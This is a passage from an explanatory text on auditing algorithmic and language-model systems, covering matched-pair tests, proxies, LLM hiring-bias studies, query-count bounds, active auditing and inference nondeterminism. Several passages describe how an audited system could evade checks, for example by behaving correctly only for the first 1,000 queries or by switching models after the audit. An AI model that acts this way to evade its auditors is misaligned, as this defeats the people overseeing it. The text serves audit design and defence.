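Could this be an accident of which applications the auditor happened to draw? If neither name had an overall advantage, each of the 68 split pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, so we would expect about 34 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from an even split. Let $b$ be the number of pairs approved only under name A and $c$ the number approved only under name B. Then

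$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(49-19)^2}{68} \approx 13.2.$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.0003, which means that a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000 if neither name had an overall advantage. (Some auditors subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 12.4 here.) The standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{68 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.0082,$$

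so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points.

Now suppose that the auditor had sent 1,000 applications under name A and a different 1,000 under name B, and got the same two approval rates. The usual test for two separate samples gives

$$z = \frac{0.461 - 0.431}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.446 \times 0.554 / 1000}} \approx 1.35,$$

where 0.446 is the overall approval rate. The p-value is about 0.18, which is not significant. The gap is the same size, but one sample might simply have contained more applicants with high incomes or fewer late payments. With matched pairs that can't happen, because both names go with the same applications. To get the same precision from separate samples, the auditor would need more than seven times as many applications under each name.

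An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points for the matched pairs. With a limit of 5 points the network passes, with 1 point it fails, and with 2 points the result is inconclusive. Because the outcome depends on the limit, there is good reason to fix it before anyone sees the results. With the separate samples, the interval would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so the result would be inconclusive even with a 5-point limit.

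If the requirement is that a name must never change a decision, the auditor needs none of these statistics. Switching the name changed the decision in 68 cases, and each one is a violation, whether name A did better (49 cases) or name B did (19 cases).

### A model that never sees the name

Suppose the lender responds by removing the name from the model's inputs but keeps the postcode. Imagine that the two groups are alike in every way that matters to the model except where they live. In group A, 70% of applicants live in the north of the city and 30% in the south, while in group B it is the other way round. The model approves 60% of applications from the north and 40% from the south. Its approval rates are then

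$$\text{A: } 0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 54\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 46\%.$$

Every matched pair will now pass, but the model still has a group gap of 8 points. Matched pairs test whether the name changes the decision, while comparing group averages tests whether outcomes differ between groups, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

In this example the postcode is a proxy, a permitted fact that carries information about a forbidden one. The auditor can build matched pairs that differ only in postcode and measure how much it affects the result. This test can't show whether the lender may use the postcode, which could depend on whether applicants in the north actually repay more often.

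Huang and Hooker, for example, analysed car insurance quotes from 34 insurers in Illinois, which the news organisation ProPublica had published. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and only her zip code changed. The average quote was \$482 a year in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, about 35% more than the \$356 average elsewhere. According to state figures, insurers' losses per vehicle were only about 12% higher in those areas.

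After allowing for these losses and for whether the address was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker estimated that each insurer charged between \$34 and \$158 more in the mostly minority areas. All 34 insurers exceeded their limit of \$18.51, which was 5% of the average premium. To look for signs that the risk figures were standing in for race, they also added an indicator for minority areas to the calculation and checked how much the weight on local risk changed. It changed by more than 10% for 16 of the insurers.

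Textbook formulas for the margin of error didn't suit this analysis because they treat any variation the auditor's equation doesn't account for as random noise. A given insurer always gave the same driver at the same address the same quote, so the unexplained variation came from pricing rules that the equation left out. When Huang and Hooker allowed for this, the standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the textbook values, depending on the insurer.

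The insurance industry objected that statewide loss figures are a poor substitute for each company's own estimates of risk. Huang and Hooker accept that factors they couldn't observe might explain part of the gaps, and they present the data to illustrate their method.

Removing names from job applications can also fail to hide applicants' race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues took out names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from what was left. The differences between groups in GPT-3.5's ratings also hardly changed. They conclude that passing a name test gives only "limited assurances".

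### Testing language models on résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a matched-pair audit of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real American job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to giving the applicant a phone interview.

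Here are the results for six of the models. A positive gap means that white names got more callbacks.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | "Yes" to white name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
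| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the other 13 favoured Black names by a statistically significant amount, and four showed no significant gap. An auditor who runs independent tests on 14 unbiased models at the usual 5% threshold has about an even chance of flagging at least one, so Gao and colleagues also divided the threshold by 14. Two of the nine gaps were then no longer significant. Because the four pairs for each posting shared a job, the team also recalculated the intervals by resampling whole postings, and its conclusions did not change.

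Differences within pairs can cancel out in an average. GPT-oss-120b's gap was close to zero, yet it gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run even under the same name, so we can't tell from this count exactly how often the name mattered.

Gao and colleagues describe their findings as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in later training may explain it. But GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model they tested, which is weak evidence about a whole generation, and queries can't show what caused the change. They also gave the models only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting. A hiring product that uses one of these models with a full job description and different instructions could well have a different gap.

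Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Each model rated the cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Across the five models, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 points, and the 95% interval included zero and stayed within 0.5 points of it. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who also found no significant gap for some models.

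Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether they could detect a bias by planting artificial gaps of known size in the rankings of emergency patients. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero. They then used an equivalence test to check whether the hiring rankings could contain a penalty as large as 0.067 of a place, which an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. They could rule out a penalty that large for hiring but not for lending or emergency care, although they had found no significant gap in any of the three.

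Their study also produced a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to white names, but the Black and white names in that part of the test were attached to different applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

The format of the question can create a gap as well. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to compare pairs of equally qualified applicants, with cues about ethnic background in the text. When the models could not declare a tie, they mostly picked whichever applicant came first, and minority applicants seemed to succeed only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

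Researchers disagree about how much proxies in anonymous résumés affect the outcome. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying the languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities listed. The models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and languages were the main clue to ethnicity. Chen and Xiao used Australian jobs and gave all applicants the same language. Their models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time, but the effect on suitability scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model may therefore be able to infer someone's background without giving it much weight, so an auditor has to test both the inference and its effect on scores.

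### Reporting the result

An audit report should let someone else repeat the audit. Huang and Hooker recommend that auditors write down the groups, the limit and the statistical test before collecting any data, and send all their queries within a short period so that the system is less likely to change during the audit. They also recommend recording the input, output, time and model version for each query. The report should also state how large a gap the audit could have missed, as Vohra and Ravikiran do, because "no significant difference" means little without that number.

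*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, argues that an audit requires both an analysis of performance and somebody responsible for acting on the findings. Otherwise a poor audit can do harm by making a system that doesn't work seem credible, known as "audit washing". If the lender announces that its model passed a test with 1,000 matched pairs, readers need to know that the pairs differed only in the name and that the model never received the name.

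## How many queries are enough?

The number of queries needed depends on the requirement. With 738 queries, an auditor can estimate a lender's approval rate to within 5 percentage points, even if the model has billions of weights. But if the model must never make a certain mistake, an auditor may learn almost nothing from a million queries about whether it meets that requirement.

### Estimating an average

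To estimate an approval rate, the auditor draws $n$ applications at random from the population that the requirement covers, sends them to the model and calculates the share it approves, $\hat p$. The true rate for the whole population is $p$. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the estimate can be off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

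If the auditor will accept a probability $\delta$ of such an error, setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. Keeping the error within 5 points then takes 3.69/0.005 = 738 queries. Keeping it within 1 point, a fifth of that margin, takes about 25 times as many, or 18,445.

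The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula. Whatever happens inside, each application comes out as a yes or a no, and the auditor only has to estimate the share of yeses, much as a pollster does. The size of the population doesn't matter either. What does matter is that the draws are random and independent and that the model stays the same throughout. (The formula still works if the outputs are partly random, as long as every query is a fresh draw.)

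Hoeffding's formula holds for any true rate, so it may give more queries than necessary. The approximation pollsters normally use gives 385 queries for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 9,604 for 1 point.

Measuring a gap between two groups takes more queries because both groups' rates are uncertain. Applying the same inequality to the difference gives $n = \ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ for each group. For an error of at most 5 points, that is 1,476 queries per group, or 2,952 in total. If one group makes up only 2% of applicants, an auditor who knows who belongs to it can query more of its members. An auditor who learns each applicant's group afterwards would need about 73,800 random applications to get 1,476 from that group.

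### Looking for a single bad input

Small samples work for averages but not for worst-case properties, which a single bad decision violates.

Take an application form with thirty yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{30}$ ways to fill it in, or about 1.07 billion, and suppose the model wrongly declines exactly one of them. If an auditor sends a million random forms, the chance of hitting the bad one is

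$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{30}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about 0.09%. To get a 95% chance by random draws, the auditor would need about 3.2 billion queries, which is three times as many as it would take to try every form once.

Trying every form is possible here, and would take twelve days at a thousand queries a second. With forty questions, it would take 35 years at the same rate, and many systems have far larger inputs. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that takes 3 × 224 × 224 numbers as input, while its auditors might have a few hundred queries.

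An auditor can't safely infer how software will behave on untested inputs from its behaviour on similar ones. An engineer who has seen a bridge hold forty tonnes can be fairly sure that it will hold thirty, but tests of software don't support this kind of inference, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Software's outputs can jump from one input to the next, and its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A correct decision on one form therefore doesn't show that the decision will be correct on a form that differs in one answer.

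The auditor can infer some untested results from what they know from other sources. If the lender uses a points table in which extra income never lowers the score, a single approval shows that every otherwise identical applicant with a higher income would also be approved. But the auditor has to know this about the table already or be allowed to inspect it.

### The rule of three

Without such knowledge, the auditor can prove compliance only by trying every input. As Le Merrer and colleagues point out, most auditors run out of queries first, and one who has found no violation by then can only make a statistical claim about how common violations could be.

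To work out that statement, let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the model fails. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in $n$ tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 tests, that limit is about one in a thousand. Le Merrer and colleagues describe the typical result as an empirical failure rate below $1/n$, but a model that fails at exactly that rate would pass all $n$ tests about 37% of the time.

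A low failure rate can still mean many failures. After a million clean queries on the thirty-question form, the rate is probably below three in a million, but more than 3,000 forms could still fail. An auditor can instead sample real applicants to bound the failure rate among them, but a model that passes 3,000 such tests could still make the mistake 100 times a year at a lender that handles 100,000 applications a year. The bound also gives little protection against fraud, because someone trying to fool the model doesn't pick forms at random.

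### Very high reliability

For some systems, even one failure in a million would be far too many. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for passenger aircraft that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. The requirement excluded software faults, which they thought unreasonable when everything else had to meet a numerical limit. For one computer used in urban trains, the failure rate had to be below one per trillion hours.

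By the rule of three, an auditor would have to watch an aircraft system run for three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, even if the system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Each aircraft also has many other critical systems.

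Developers normally fix the faults that testing finds, but reliability may still improve too slowly to avoid the long wait. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test records from a command and control system. After its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and a statistical model predicted 289 more before the next failure. After its 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the model predicted 1,054 more. The predicted time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold.

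Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw diminishing returns from finding and fixing faults in software. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to rule that out was to run the program for a long time again.

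Littlewood and Strigini stressed that better statistics would not help, because the problem is a shortage of information. In 1993 they concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would raise the level of reliability one could demonstrate, but not by enough. Testing can still be useful for more modest goals. They give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A regulator who wants a loan model to make fewer mistakes than a loan officer has a similar goal, and may need only a few thousand tests.

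### What experiments can identify

So far the auditor has assumed nothing about what is in the box. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how much more one can learn by assuming a limit on the machine's size.

Moore's machines have a memory. At any moment a machine is in one of a finite number of states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input determine the next state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and watches the outputs, but can't see the state.

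Moore proved that a long enough experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter knows how many states it could have, any two states behave differently under some sequence of inputs, and every state can be reached from every other. Without the last condition, one press of a button could put part of the machine out of reach for good. Even when all three conditions hold, the experimenter learns only how the machine behaves, as with Shannon's electrical networks.

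Without a limit on the number of states, no experiment is enough. Moore showed that for any machine and any experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. For example, a lending system could follow the points table for its first 1,000 queries and decline everyone after that. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 queries would miss the change. But the system would need more than 1,000 states to keep count, so an auditor who knew that it had at most 50 could rule this out.

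A limit on the number of states makes it possible to identify a machine, but doing so can still take a very large number of queries. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to wire a machine with ten states, two buttons and two possible outputs. A lock that opens after the right sequence of thirty presses on two buttons needs only about thirty states, but there are $2^{30}$ sequences to try, or about a billion.

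### Choosing each query from the answers so far

An ordinary loan model has no memory, so the equivalent of Moore's limit is a limit on the rules that the model could be following. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone who earns at least a certain amount and nobody who earns less, and that this cut-off is one of 64 values: £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £64,000. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns £32,000. If the answer is "approve", the cut-off is £32,000 or less, and if it is "decline", the cut-off is higher. Either answer rules out half the possible cut-offs, so six such queries leave only one. If the auditor also knows the incomes of the two groups, they can then calculate the group gap exactly, without 2,952 random queries.

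But the calculated gap could be badly wrong if the lender also declines everyone from one district. Unless one of the six test applicants came from there, the answers will fit an income cut-off perfectly, and the auditor will have no warning. If the two groups have the same incomes, all 64 candidates have a gap of zero, so the lender would pass without answering any queries.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned this idea into a general method for measuring the group gap:

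1. List every model that the lender could be using. This list is called the hypothesis class.
2. Calculate the group gap for each model on the list.
3. If the largest and smallest gaps are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, stop and report the midpoint, which can't be off by more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise send a query, cross out every model that would have answered differently, and go back to step 3.

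The auditor doesn't have to identify the model, because it is enough that all the remaining candidates have nearly the same gap. To choose the best query, let $V$ be the set of remaining candidates and $V[x,y]$ the ones that would still remain if application $x$ got answer $y$. The number of further queries needed in the worst case is

$$\text{Cost}(V) = 1 + \min_x \max_y\, \text{Cost}(V[x,y]),$$

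or zero if the gaps are already close enough. The auditor picks the application whose least helpful answer would still leave the least work. Yan and Zhang proved that no method without random choices can guarantee fewer queries.

Even approximating this number of queries takes too much computing for any sizeable list. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a more practical method. The auditor guesses a model and finds a set of applications that would determine the gap if the guess were right. If the lender's answers contradict the guess, the auditor guesses again.

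The number of queries this saves depends on which models are on the list. For linear models with $d$ features, where the features in each group follow a bell curve, the number of queries needed is roughly the smaller of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features and an error of 1 percentage point, that is on the order of 20 queries rather than 10,000. But if the models on the list can produce every possible combination of answers to far more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ applications, random sampling is in some cases close to the best possible method.

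Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the hypothesis class and how applicants in each group are distributed. They also want the audit's result to hold even if the lender later switches to another model in that class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. By the end of the audit, the models that fit those answers all have nearly the same gap, so switching between them can't change it much.

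In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) showed the limits of this protection. If the lender's model could give any combination of answers, the answer to one application would carry no information about the others. No way of choosing queries would then protect better than random sampling, which protects very little. If a group has 10,000 possible applicants and the auditor has queried 1,000, the lender can treat the other 9,000 however it likes, so the group's approval rate could be anywhere in a range of 90 percentage points. Godinot and colleagues add that large modern models come close to being this flexible, and that Yan and Zhang had tried their method only on linear models and small datasets.

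The auditor also usually has to get the list from the company. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, warn that every extra assumption saves queries but gives the company another way to manipulate the audit. They want outside checks on what the company declares, such as legal powers to inspect its servers.

### Active auditing of language models

Nobody can list all the language models that might be behind an interface, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, used small language models as surrogates, simpler models fitted to the target model's outputs. They measured the gap in how accurately the target model judged texts about two different groups. This gap is the difference between the two groups' AUROCs. A group's AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher toxicity score to a randomly chosen toxic comment about that group than to a randomly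 chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

After every batch of answers, Hartmann and colleagues' program fits two surrogates that both match the target model's scores so far to within a tolerance. One has the largest gap that this allows, and the other has the smallest. The program then queries the texts on which the two disagree most. The researchers tested this method on a deliberately biased toxicity detector and on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a limit. In the comparison method, the auditor samples at random within each group.

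| Target model | Error limit | Random sampling within groups | Active auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Toxicity detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The largest reduction in queries, 41-fold, is uncertain because the 95% interval for the figure of 5,956 runs from 1,268 to 7,652. It also comes from the detector with the planted bias. With GPT-4.1-mini, active auditing reduced queries about fivefold at the strict limit and only slightly at the loose one, and it did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

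This is compatible with Godinot and colleagues' result, because they asked what an auditor can guarantee against a company that may switch to any model consistent with its answers, while Hartmann and colleagues measured the error on a model that didn't change. Hartmann and colleagues' method saves queries if the surrogates can learn from some texts how the target model will score others.

If the surrogates can't imitate the target model well, the limits they produce may not contain the true gap. For the toxicity detector, the limits contained it more than 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini they did so less often, and Hartmann and colleagues advise treating such limits as a working indication rather than a guarantee. This matters because an auditor in the field doesn't know the true gap and has to decide from the limits when to stop. The method also requires texts already labelled with the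 right answer and the group, and the repeated fitting takes a lot of computing. The method makes most sense when queries are expensive or limited.

An auditor who only wants to sort a model into one of two categories may need even fewer queries. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) consider an auditor who has a collection of models, knows which ones had political material in their training data, for example, and wants to classify a new one. Let $r$ be the number of independent ways in which the models' answers differ. For each of these ways, some share of the queries reveals nothing about it, and $\rho$ is the largest such share. With enough models in the collection, $\ln(\delta/2r)/\ln\rho$ queries are sufficient to do better than guessing, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $r$ is 3 and $\delta$ is 0.05, that is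 46 queries when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 7 when $\rho$ is 0.5. However, the auditor needs a collection of models that differ in the same ways as the new one.

### Several groups

With more than two groups, the auditor may want the largest gap in rates between any two of them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares three approaches. The auditor can reconstruct the whole model, which takes more queries as the hypothesis class becomes more complex. The auditor can also estimate each group's rate separately, which takes a number of queries proportional to the number of groups. In the third approach, which Ajarra and Basu propose, the auditor submits one applicant from each group together and receives only the differences between the decisions. The auditor keeps every pattern of differences that fits the answers so far, and submits only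 combinations on which the remaining patterns disagree.

On three standard datasets, this method generally gave a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than the other two approaches, although reconstruction sometimes reduced the error almost to zero when the true model was among the candidates. Ajarra and Basu don't report how many queries their method saves for a given error. With four groups, each combined query contains four applications, so 1,000 combined queries amount to 4,000 ordinary ones.

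The basic method assumes that the possible patterns are known and that the owner answers honestly. To handle some false answers, Ajarra and Basu have the auditor repeat each query with similar applications and use the most common answer. This works if similar applications normally get the same answer and fewer than half the answers are wrong. By their formula, an audit of 1,000 combined queries at 95% confidence needs 34 repetitions of each if 10% of the answers are wrong, and 530 if 40% are.

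### Testing many properties at once

An audit often covers dozens of requirements, and each additional estimate is another chance to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of $m$ estimates are accurate, the auditor can divide $\delta$ by $m$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating one rate to within 5 percentage points takes 738 queries, estimating a hundred rates takes 1,659, and estimating a million takes 3,501. The number grows this slowly only if every query is used to estimate every rate. For example, an auditor can send a chatbot a random sample of questions and check each answer for a hundred different faults.

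Auditing subgroups takes many more queries, because each applicant counts only towards their own subgroup. Four races, two genders, five age bands and ten regions make 400 subgroups. The formula gives 1,937 queries for each, or 774,800 in total.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms, which is why Gao and colleagues divided their significance threshold by 14 when they tested 14 language models. With 100 tests and a threshold divided by 100, each test needs about 2.4 times as many queries to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. A less strict standard, like the one Kline and colleagues used for large employers, needs fewer queries but allows more false alarms. Under either standard, the auditor has to count every test, including those left out of the report.

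An auditor can use far fewer queries by asking a narrower question. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) tests whether a model still depends on a feature its developers were supposed to remove, such as an applicant's exact location. It changes the location, recalculates anything that follows from it, such as distance to work, and checks whether the prediction changes. For 240 test cases, this took between 6,240 and 31,200 queries, depending on the setting. SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among all the features, needed about 2.5 million.

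Mazhar and Galhotra's auditor has to declare which features depend on the one being tested. If the auditor leaves out distance to work, for example, the test can miss any influence that passes through it. Declaring too many features was less harmful in their experiments because it caused false alarms but didn't hide failures.

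## What if the same input gives different outputs?

Suppose the lender replaces its neural network with a language model. An auditor submits an application and gets "approve", then submits it again an hour later and gets "decline". The software may have drawn its words at random, the server may have been busier, the service may have stored the first application and used it in answering the second, or the lender may have switched to another model. The auditor can deal with all of these causes, but in different ways.

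### Random sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If "approve" scores 2, "decline" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower, the model outputs "approve" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should always be "approve".

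The probability of each output stays the same as long as the model, the input and the settings do, even though nobody can predict a single output. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model approves application $x$. To learn how the model treats one applicant, an auditor estimates $p(x)$ by sending that application many times. A population's approval rate is the average of $p(x)$ over everyone in it, and the auditor uses these rates to calculate the gap between groups.

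Some requirements need rewording. If identical applicants must get identical decisions, the model fails as soon as the same application gets two different answers. A regulator could keep this requirement, which would in effect ban random sampling, or could require only that identical applicants have the same chance of approval.

Worst-case properties also become harder to test. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one particular question once in 1,000 times, an auditor who asks every possible question once will almost certainly miss it. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to ask that one question about 3,000 times, without getting a dangerous answer, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

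### Repeats or new cases?

An auditor with 1,000 queries can send 1,000 different applications, or send fewer applications several times each. The better choice depends on two kinds of variation. The between-case variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much $p(x)$ differs from one application to another. The within-case variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much the answers to the same application vary from run to run, averaged over applications. If the auditor draws $m$ applications at random and runs each one $k$ times, the standard error of the average approval rate is

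$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}.$$

For example, a model that approves 60% of applications overall, with individual chances of approval typically about 20 points above or below that, could have a between-case variance of 0.04 and a within-case variance of 0.20. The table shows what an auditor can achieve with 1,000 queries at these variances.

| Applications | Runs of each | Standard error of the average, in points | Standard error for one typical application, in points |
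|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 1.4 |

The within-case part of the formula is the same in every row because the auditor always makes 1,000 runs. The between-case part grows as the auditor uses fewer applications to represent the whole population. The auditor should therefore test new applications to judge the population, and repeat the same application to judge a particular applicant.

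Repeats can also make sense for a population if cases are expensive to prepare, for example because a lawyer has to write each one. With these variances, if preparing a case cost as much as 20 runs, the best use of a budget would be to run each case ten times.

Sampling also affects matched pairs. With the variances above, two runs of the same application under the same name would give different answers 40% of the time, so a single pair with different answers doesn't show that the name mattered. McNemar's test still works for the average effect, because chance disagreements are equally likely to favour either name. But to find effects that cancel out in the average, the auditor needs a baseline for how often answers differ under the same name, which requires running applications twice under name A and twice under name B.

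Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be an applicant's chances under the two names. Pairs with different names are expected to disagree more often than pairs with the same name, by the average of $(p_A(x)-p_B(x))^2$. If changing the name raises half the applicants' chances by 20 points and lowers the other half's by 20 points, the average gap is zero but disagreement rises from 40% to 44%. Gao and colleagues would have needed a baseline from same-name pairs to say how many of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 split pairs were due to the name.

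### Variation at temperature zero

Models often give different outputs for the same input even when the temperature is set to 0, which should make them repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer gets 0 if it adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1.

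*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which numbers are added, which can change how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. Many people had blamed graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the lab showed that a chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

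According to slides from UNC Charlotte, a lab ran the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 outputs were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this change reduced the amount of text a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced per second by about 61.5%. The paper also describes a later system, LLM-42, that enforces repeatable outputs only for the requests that need them.

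*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the random draws repeatable but has no effect on rounding or batching. The same input can therefore still give different outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding can also affect outputs above temperature 0, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws.

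The software that runs a model, called an inference engine, can make a much larger difference. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same open models on five widely used engines and on a reference program. They kept the weights, the temperature of 0 and the hardware the same, and processed one request at a time. On a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, one model got 78.5% right on the reference program and 61.9% on the engine Ollama, and its answers to more than 360 of the problems differed between the two. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get round its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines.

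Repeating the test on one engine wouldn't have revealed this, because each engine got the same mathematics score with all twelve seeds. Pape and colleagues attribute some of the differences to default settings that engineers can correct, and the rest to numerical shortcuts that make the engines faster. Either way, an auditor who tests a downloaded copy of a model hasn't necessarily tested the service that runs it.

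### Memory and personalisation

A system may also use information that isn't in the query, such as the user's location, account details or earlier conversations. The full input is then the query plus this information, so two people who type the same words are running different tests. For this reason, Sweeney cleared her browser's cookies before every search.

An auditor can clear the history or open a new account for every query so that one test doesn't influence the next, as the first half of a matched pair could with a human committee. But the results then describe only how the system treats new users. To find out how it treats someone with two years of stored conversations, the auditor has to build similar histories on test accounts and vary them like any other part of the input.

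### Silent updates

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. Companies retrain models, change the hidden instructions that accompany each query and move to new hardware, often without telling users. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one of its models.

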